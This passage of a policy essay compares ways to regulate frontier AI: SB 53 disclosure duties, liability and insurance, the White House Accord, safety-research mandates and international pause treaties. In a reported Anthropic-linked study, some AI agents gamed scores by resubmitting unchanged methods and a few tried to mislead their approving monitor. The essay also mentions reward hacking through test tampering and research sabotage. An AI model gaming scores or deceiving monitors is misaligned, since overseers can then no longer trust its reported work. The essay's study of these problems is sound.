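Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. A statute might cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeded a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change too fast to write rules for each one. The duties could cover things that testing a model would not reveal, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage critical systems.

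This structure would work with strict or mild duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them. They describe reducing uncertainty about the risks as one of regulation's main tasks, and arguably the main one for now. Disclosure would help with that without first requiring agreement on a safety limit.

A spending threshold would miss a company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

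### The marginal-risk argument

A developer can also argue that its release has little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to existing risk, because comparable models are already available. This argument is sometimes sound. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a virus, blocking a second model that gives no more help protects nobody.

The argument becomes a problem when every developer makes it. Suppose the models already on sale create a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000. Four companies then release new models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, and each release adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk.

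| Company | Yearly risk before its release | Yearly risk after its release | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 50% |
| B | 1.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 33% |
| C | 2 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 25% |
| D | 2.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 20% |

Each of the four companies can truthfully say that its model adds only half the risk that the rule in the invented application allows. Company D can also claim the smallest proportional increase, although its model adds as much risk as company A's. Together, the four models have tripled the total risk. If each company released two such models a year, the total would reach 9 in 10,000 after two years.

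The argument also gives companies an excuse for keeping a model on sale. If four models are equally good at planning an attack, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change little, because the attacker could use another. But withdrawing all four would help.

A regulator can keep the standard from loosening with each release by limiting what developers may compare their models with. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer may therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already public, but not a rival's chatbot.

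The marginal risk argument is much weaker for loss of control. Similar models at two companies can each escape, so the second adds a danger of its own. The company with the most capable model also cannot use the argument, at least for the abilities that put it ahead.

### What California requires

SB 53 became law in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stronger SB 1047. FPF, a privacy think tank, notes in *California's SB 53* (2025) that the new bill dropped several of SB 1047's disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

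The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including training after the first run. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

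| What a large developer must provide | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify major changes | The public |
| A report on each new model, summarising risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No later than release | The public |
| A summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
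| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in an emergency |

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not let the state block a release.

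Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a dangerous model without the company having to report the theft under this rule. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that under this approach companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave the public exposed. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules. The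 American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI adds that a company would not have to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on sale.

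ARI's last point is slightly too strong, because a developer must follow its own framework, which may promise safeguards. But the developer can rewrite the framework and publish its reasons, and companies do change such commitments, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its promise to pause.

California has begun to fill the gap with two laws, signed by Newsom, that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November 2026 the state went further and proposed safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

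### Liability and insurance

Disclosure laws leave the courts to deal with harm after it happens. Tort law lets people sue a company whose carelessness injured them, which gives companies a reason to prevent accidents even if no regulator foresaw them. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, the maker of a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*). Senators from both parties want to add criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

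Amodei thinks regulation should add to liability rather than replace it, so his November proposal would keep even compliant companies liable, as InfoCom reports. SB 53 similarly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. This is sensible when nobody knows how to write a complete safety rule. If compliance excused a company from liability, the company would have little financial reason to fix a danger the rule didn't cover.

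Liability gives a company too little incentive to reduce risk when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells a model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 billion in damage a year but save the company just $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay no more than that for it.

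A government could require developers to buy insurance. Insurers might demand safeguards before issuing a policy, and the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk, which would lose it money if too low. For $100 billion of cover, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 implies a premium of at least $1 billion, while 1 in 10,000 implies at least $10 million. The insurer in the invented application would have the same inconclusive evidence as the regulator, so it would probably charge close to the higher figure or refuse to sell a policy.

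No insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion either. The nuclear industry had a similar problem on a smaller scale when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor owners now have to buy private insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability beyond that. Reactors also need a licence, so the United States has never relied on liability alone to keep them safe.

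### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of oversight:

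1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

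The external auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended. The Accord sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company could pass that audit without showing that its remaining risk was acceptable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies plan to work out standards together in regular meetings. Crowell & Moring warns that those meetings could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

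The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to review compliance by then too (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

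The administration presents this as its alternative to regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ten days earlier, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reported that Trump had promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and had pointed to the existing justice system as the remedy for wrongdoing.

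Prosecutors can punish fraud or an ordinary hack after the event, but they could do little useful after a pandemic. The administration's other argument is that strict rules would let China catch up. InfoCom reports that Amodei, who starts from the same rivalry, instead wants tighter controls on exports to China so that American companies keep their lead and can develop models more carefully. The administration has undercut its own argument by approving chip sales to Chinese buyers, which would also help China catch up.

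### Why disclosure is easy to pass and hard to use

Disclosure is politically the easiest option. It takes no product off the market, and officials don't have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Large developers already write most of the documents it would require. California enacted a disclosure law after stronger duties failed to become law, and New York and Illinois adopted similar laws.

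Democrats will probably ask for more when they take over Congress in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI dangers, though they may meet White House resistance. A law making parts of the Accord compulsory is still more likely, especially since the signatories agreed that legislation might make sense over time. The dispute would then be over whether the law overrides stricter state laws.

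Disclosure works best when readers can act on what they learn. A shopper with a nut allergy can avoid a biscuit labelled as containing nuts, but someone who reads that a model might help start a pandemic can't avoid the pandemic by not using the model. Employees, investors, insurers and legislators can do more, but only if the disclosures are specific. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that transparency alone is insufficient, and cited tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

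Liability also gives companies a reason to be vague about risk. A developer that publishes "we cannot rule out a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year" has given future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger, so its lawyers will prefer a phrase like "very low". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate.

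Disclosure would be much more useful if somebody had the power to respond to it. ARI wants any federal law to give government experts the authority to act when reports reveal an imminent catastrophe. That power would help with a danger that was already obvious, but not with a model whose risk nobody could estimate.

### How the example application fares

The developer that can defend only the claim that its risk is "below 1 in 100" releases its model. If it is a large developer under SB 53, it publishes its framework and a summary of its risk assessment, and sends the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use. If it has signed the Accord, it also hires an auditor. It doesn't have to publish the 1 in 100 figure.

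If five companies released models on the same evidence, the public could be confident only that the combined yearly risk was below about 5 in 100. State officials would normally get a report within 15 days of a critical safety incident. They could pass it to the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 would not let them order the company to withdraw the model.

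## Requiring developers to fund safety research

A research mandate would make a developer pay for research to estimate its model's risk. Disclosure laws, by contrast, let a company announce that it cannot estimate the risk and keep selling the model. Supporters of a mandate argue that developers can't show their models are safe because the necessary science doesn't exist yet, and that the companies earning money from the models should pay for it. A government could make the mandate its only measure or combine it with any of the other options.

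Without a mandate, AI developers will probably spend too little on safety research. Suppose a developer spends $500 million and learns how to detect a scheming model. Once it publishes the method, rivals can copy it, and the public gains far more than the developer can charge for. If the developer spends the same money on a stronger model, it keeps most of the revenue. A mandate that covers every frontier developer would raise safety spending without putting any of them at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

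### The one-third proposal

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* the following year. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, a share comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. The research would include ways to assess whether a model is inclined to use its dangerous abilities, which a developer needs once it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause harm.

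Bengio and his colleagues wrote that nobody knows whether technical work can solve safety problems in time, so funding it may not be enough. They added that extreme governance measures would be needed if safety remained too difficult.

Legislators in 2025 and 2026 have concentrated on duties other than funding safety research. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Other federal legislation would give a permanent legal basis to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which offers computing to researchers, according to Roll Call. That would help academics who study safety, but taxpayers rather than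 developers would pay for it. The White House Accord doesn't set an amount of computing for safety research either (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

### What a third would cost Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough about its spending for a rough estimate. Gan, an economist, takes the figures from the company's stock market filing and its own measurements. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, mainly research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but that estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels.

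The filing does not separate research from internal use and free users, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | If research used 73% of compute | If research used 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Safety research at 6% of that | $0.24 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Safety research at one third | $1.35 billion | $0.93 billion |
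| One third, as a share of all compute | 24% | 17% |

On the higher estimate, a one-third rule would cost about $5.4 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion now. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per AI chip, that would pay for roughly 300,000 chips running continuously. On either estimate, safety research would get about five and a half times as much compute as it does now. These figures exclude salaries, which a rule based on the whole research budget would include.

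### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has already promised a share of this size. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised resources. According to Quartz's account of the same reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its budget never came close to 20%. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into its wider research. Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest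 hardware.

Fortune's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the team, and these figures may leave out safety work by other OpenAI staff. But nobody outside the company could check or enforce the pledge.

OpenAI's promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it applied only to compute the company had already secured, and its supply was growing. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's stock is 10% of the total next year and 1.25% after four years. To prevent this, a mandate would have to apply to each year's compute or spending.

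### Three ways to run a mandate

| | Fixed share spent in-house | Levy paid into an independent fund | Reserved computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the research | The company | The fund's board and its expert reviewers | The company, or outside groups that receive the compute |
| What auditors check | Budgets, staff time and compute records | The spending or sales that determine the bill | Use of the chips and publication of the results |
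| Easiest way to game it | Relabel product work as safety work | Move spending into a category or country that the levy misses | Publish work of little value and do the useful work elsewhere |

#### A fixed share spent in-house

A developer that spends the required safety funding itself can study its newest models before anyone outside the company sees them, and it employs many of the people best able to do the work. But it has little reason to look for evidence that would stop its own products, and it can meet the requirement with research that serves its commercial interests.

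Auditors would also need records that companies may not keep. In its filing, quoted by Gan, Anthropic says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A law could require companies to keep these records, but staff would still choose how to label each experiment.

#### A levy into an independent fund

An independent fund could pay for work that companies would avoid, such as attempts to show that a particular model is deceptive. There is a precedent in Britain's gambling industry. Companies used to decide how much to give towards research and treatment for gambling harm, and some gave token sums. In April 2025 the government replaced these voluntary donations with a compulsory levy on companies' takings, and a fifth of the money goes to research.

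The levy would be the easiest of the three designs to audit, because tax officials would not have to decide what counts as safety research. If the government based it on AI research spending, it could use the same figure to decide which companies must pay, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for regulating frontier developers generally. But companies would then have a reason to record research as product engineering. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would be harder to avoid, since few companies make the chips, but it would also fall on hospitals and weather forecasters that use them.

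Outside researchers can do little with developers' money unless the developers also give them access to frontier models. A fund can also collect fees for decades without achieving its purpose. American nuclear utilities paid a fee for permanent waste disposal from 1983 to 2014. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository for the waste because politicians never settled where to put it.

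#### Reserved computing power

The AI Futures Project would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the results, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. By default, companies would also have to publish the code, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

Requiring companies to publish the research they do on chips reserved for safety is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research. A company that used those chips to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and, by publishing the results, share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that it published the work.

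Requiring companies to publish too much could make the research less useful, because they would keep their best algorithms out of any experiment they had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise the share once the rules seemed to work. It also considers a version without compulsory publication, in which auditors confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much the company could gain from any resulting advance in capability.

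A requirement to reserve a share of compute for safety research also doesn't specify which other uses the company must cut. Taking compute from customers raises prices or lengthens queues but does not delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows new models, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one. Gan estimates that, on baseline assumptions, capability research is the cheaper source once it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest a figure of 73%, which may put it above that threshold, though the figure includes free users and internal use.

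Gan also finds that a mandate does more good if the required share starts high and falls than if it stays constant, even when the overall cost to customers is the same. This is because early safety knowledge protects every later model. In the simulation, the best schedule starts at more than a third of all compute and drops to 5% about halfway to the most advanced AI in the scenario. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, compared with 58% under a constant share. The 75% is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between schedules is more informative than the percentages.

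### Research that serves safety and capability

Much of the best safety research also makes models more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Christiano was interested in safety, but OpenAI later used the technique to teach language models to follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT.

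Several current areas of safety research also have commercial value. Customers and people worried about dishonest AI both want models that make fewer unsupported claims. Reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the user wanted, is a warning sign for alignment. It also makes a coding assistant useless if the assistant passes its tests by tampering with them. Developers can even use a test of whether a model can automate AI research as a training target.

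A definition of safety research that covered only work without commercial value would exclude much of what researchers need to do. A broader one would let a company count improvements it was going to make anyway, so its reported safety spending could rise fivefold without any new research.

Gan tests how much this overlap matters. If safety work does not advance capability, a regulator that sets a fixed share without knowing how productive the research will be leaves catastrophe risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator would. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 percentage points, because the rule slows the company less than the regulator expected and the regulator could have required a larger share for the same slowdown. These results come from a set of simple rules in one model, but they suggest that a regulator should measure the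 overlap before addressing most other issues.

### Whether money is the bottleneck

Extra spending helps most when researchers already know what to try but lack the staff or chips to try it. This is true of some safety problems, and AI is making them cheap to work on.

#### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic tested whether AI agents could repair known faults in other models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and giving in to users who try to get around safeguards.

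Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero. A separate evaluator rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. It also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvement was real.

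For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

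Chen and colleagues caution that the contest was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. A few tried to mislead the monitor that approved their methods. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

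One test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This kind of work costs so little that it hardly needs a mandate. If each of the 1,601 attempts took the standard half hour, the training used about 800 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1,600 at the price assumed above. The agents and the evaluations cost more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of $5.4 billion a year.

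#### Problems without a score

The agents succeeded because they could use benchmarks to check whether each attempt had worked. A developer facing a safety requirement has a harder problem, because nobody has a reliable score for whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Agents can't optimize for this without a score, and if the score is flawed, they might learn to raise it without making the model safer.

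*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes what could go wrong if developers automate the harder research anyway. The agents could sabotage the research, or it could fail despite everyone's best efforts. The paper focuses on a third danger, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developer wrongly believes that its next model is safe. More funding could make this worse, because the volume of research would grow much faster than the number of people able to check it.

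Some research also has to happen in sequence. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when models work on their own for days, which would make each experiment much longer. If an experiment takes two weeks and each one depends on the result of the last, researchers can complete at most 26 a year, however many chips they have.

Gan represents these limits with a formula for the speed of safety research:

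speed = ψ + (1 − ψ) × √(s / s₀)

Here s₀ is the original share of compute spent on safety, s is the new share, and ψ is the part of safety progress that needs no dedicated compute. Gan's baseline sets ψ at one half. If a one-third rule made the share 5.5 times larger, research would go 0.5 + 0.5 × √5.5 ≈ 1.67 times as fast, so ten years of work would take about six. If ψ were nine tenths, research would go only about 13% faster. Nobody has measured ψ, and the square root is also an assumption, but the calculation shows why safety progress need not speed up in proportion to spending.

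Money to hire researchers would help more if enough trained researchers were available. At $150 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, $5.4 billion would pay 18,000 researchers, many times the number who now work on technical AI safety. A mandate that began at a third would therefore lead developers to bid against each other for the same few experts and would produce a lot of hasty work. A smaller share that grew over several years would give universities time to train more researchers.

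### Political prospects

A research mandate leaves products on the market, which makes it easier to accept than a refusal or a cap. It would still cost the largest developers billions of dollars, and they would say that it helped China. The Institute for Progress suggests a milder approach, which is to offer incentives for moving resources out of dangerous automated AI research. But companies could also earn these incentives by serving more customers with existing models, so the incentives might produce no safety research.

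The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation. A reader commenting on the project's post disagrees because no existing statute mentions how companies allocate compute. The commenter also doubts that the most likely substitutes, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, would work. If the commenter is right, the government would need a new law, which Trump would probably veto.

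States have more room to impose such a requirement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a state that charged developers a third of their research budgets would probably lose those developers to neighbouring states.

A national minimum share for safety research is therefore very unlikely before 2029. A requirement to publish the share is much more plausible, because Anthropic has already estimated its own. The companies that signed the White House Accord could agree on a common definition when they adopt their minimum standards in January 2027. If companies published their shares, outsiders could see a fall from 6% to 2%, which they could not do when OpenAI's team was asking for chips.

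### While the research is unfinished

A research mandate leaves open whether the developer in the hypothetical application may release its model. If the mandate is the only rule, the developer can release the model as long as it funds research, even though it can only show that the yearly risk is "below 1 in 100". The public bears that risk until the research succeeds, which is not guaranteed.

Gan's baseline model roughly estimates that, at the original level of safety spending, knowledge accumulates fast enough to cut the danger a hundredfold in about four and a half years. With 5.5 times the compute, it takes a little under three. The developer would still have to prove to the regulator that the danger had fallen.

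A regulator could require developers to fund safety research and also refuse them permission to release new models. This would protect the public in the meantime, but it could shrink the safety research budget. A company that can't sell its new model earns less, and if it cuts its research spending in response, its safety contribution falls too. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the contribution in dollars for several years, based on what the company spent before the refusal.

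## Coordinated international pauses

Even if one government refuses permission for a model, caps capability or makes developers pay for research, a company in another country can still train the same model. Governments could instead agree to halt or slow frontier development together and check each other's compliance.

### Why a halt has to be joint

A company or country that stops alone loses its lead, and the danger continues because its rivals carry on. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the mildest form of solo restraint "burning a lead". The leader slows down and uses its head start to work on safety, so it has only as much time as its lead, which is short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their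 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Greenblatt thought a real proof of safety would take many years.

A careful developer could also stop competing and publish safety research for everyone. This would help a little, but the developers that kept competing would pose the same risks as before.

Carlsmith argues against ruling out restraint in advance. He says that if someone accepts that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI down a lot, but still refuses ever to slow down, their plan for those scenarios is to die. This argument supports being able to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", more than it supports stopping today.

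### Halting and slowing

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, comes close to advocating an indefinite halt. As Carlsmith describes his proposal, the world would not build AI that is simultaneously general, autonomous and highly capable, and would build more limited "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith suspects these tools would deliver less than Aguirre hopes.

A conditional international halt ends when developers can show that it is safe to continue, so it is an affirmative safety requirement applied across borders. The best-known call for one is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, and Hinton and Bengio were among the first. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it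 can be done safely and controllably. It does not specify a capability threshold or who would enforce the prohibition.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, supplied those details a month later in a draft treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The halt is formally conditional, but Carlsmith describes the draft as aimed purely at stopping further progress. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability and include a realistic way to earn permission for the next one.

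An agreed slowdown does not stop development completely. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress summarises it as a call for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories therefore asked for the means to slow development but left open when to use them.

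#### Amodei's case against a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei opposes a pause but supports a slower pace, with training and technical progress continuing. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

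In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

Amodei's first reason is a much stronger argument against a pause by America alone than against one that China also observes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. The benefits of AI are a reason against any pause, joint or not, but they show only that delay has a downside. The third reason depends on companies being able to build AI safely, which no developer has been able to show. Amodei may be right that they can, but a regulator with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could not accept his belief as evidence.

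### The incentives of two states

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether this description is right depends on what the two states believe about catastrophe.

Suppose states A and B each choose to pause or to race. The tables show invented scores for how good each outcome is, with A's score first. A state that wins the race alone gets 100, and the loser gets 20. If both pause, they share the eventual benefits and get 60 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but losses from the contest lower the average score to 50.

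| No risk of catastrophe | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| A races | 100, 20 | 50, 50 |

If B pauses, A gets 100 by racing and 60 by pausing. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and 20 by pausing. A therefore races in either case. B faces the same payoffs and also races, so each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both paused.

The scores in the table change if both states believe that racing could kill everyone, an outcome that scores 0. In Carlsmith's illustration, the chance of extinction is 50% if a state builds superintelligence itself, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. This example simplifies the first two figures to 50% whenever either state races. Every score then falls by half, except when both pause, where it falls by a tenth.

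| Catastrophe hits both | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 54, 54 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 25, 25 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses (54 against 50), but still does better by racing if B races (25 against 10). The two stable outcomes are that both states pause or both race, and each state does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

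In a stag hunt, the states still need to trust each other. If A puts probability q on B really pausing, A's expected payoff is 54q + 10(1 − q) from pausing and 50q + 25(1 − q) from racing, so pausing is better only if q is above about 79%. If both states think racing carries an 80% chance of extinction, that threshold falls to about 15%. Governments that fear catastrophe more therefore need less trust in each other and can accept weaker verification.

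Carlsmith notes that a race between two developers may also be more dangerous than one developer racing alone, since each could fail in its own way. If both racing raised the chance of extinction to 85%, developer A would score 7.5 by racing and 10 by pausing, so it would pause even if developer B didn't.

The cooperative outcome disappears if one government thinks the danger is imaginary. That government acts on the first table and races, so its rival does better by racing too. This is the main weakness of the hopeful argument, because both governments have dismissed the danger fairly recently. Trump has called an AI takeover a hoax. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

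### What a treaty would have to do

#### Define the prohibited activity

MIRI's draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and allows those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, so the treaty would stop the development of new frontier models. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may each build, which would slow development without stopping it.

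Governments can measure compute and electricity today. An international compute limit, like a domestic one, would have to fall as algorithms improved, because developers could reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI therefore also wants to forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Nobody has a definition of forbidden research that inspectors could apply consistently, since many experiments serve both safety and capability.

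#### Count the chips

The draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022, and keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is so low because larger clusters could reach 10^24 operations much faster. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in AI training, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach that total even at full speed, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 could do it in 28 hours.

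Counting new chips is practical because few companies make them. Carlsmith mentions TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC needs. Finding chips already sold is harder. If American companies deliver all of the nearly 880,000 chips that the US government has approved for Chinese buyers, and 1% later disappear, nearly 8,800 chips will be unaccounted for.

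#### Inspect data centres

Inspectors could enter a declared data centre today, count its chips and read its electricity meters. If a treaty let companies keep serving customers, inspectors would also need to distinguish training from ordinary use.

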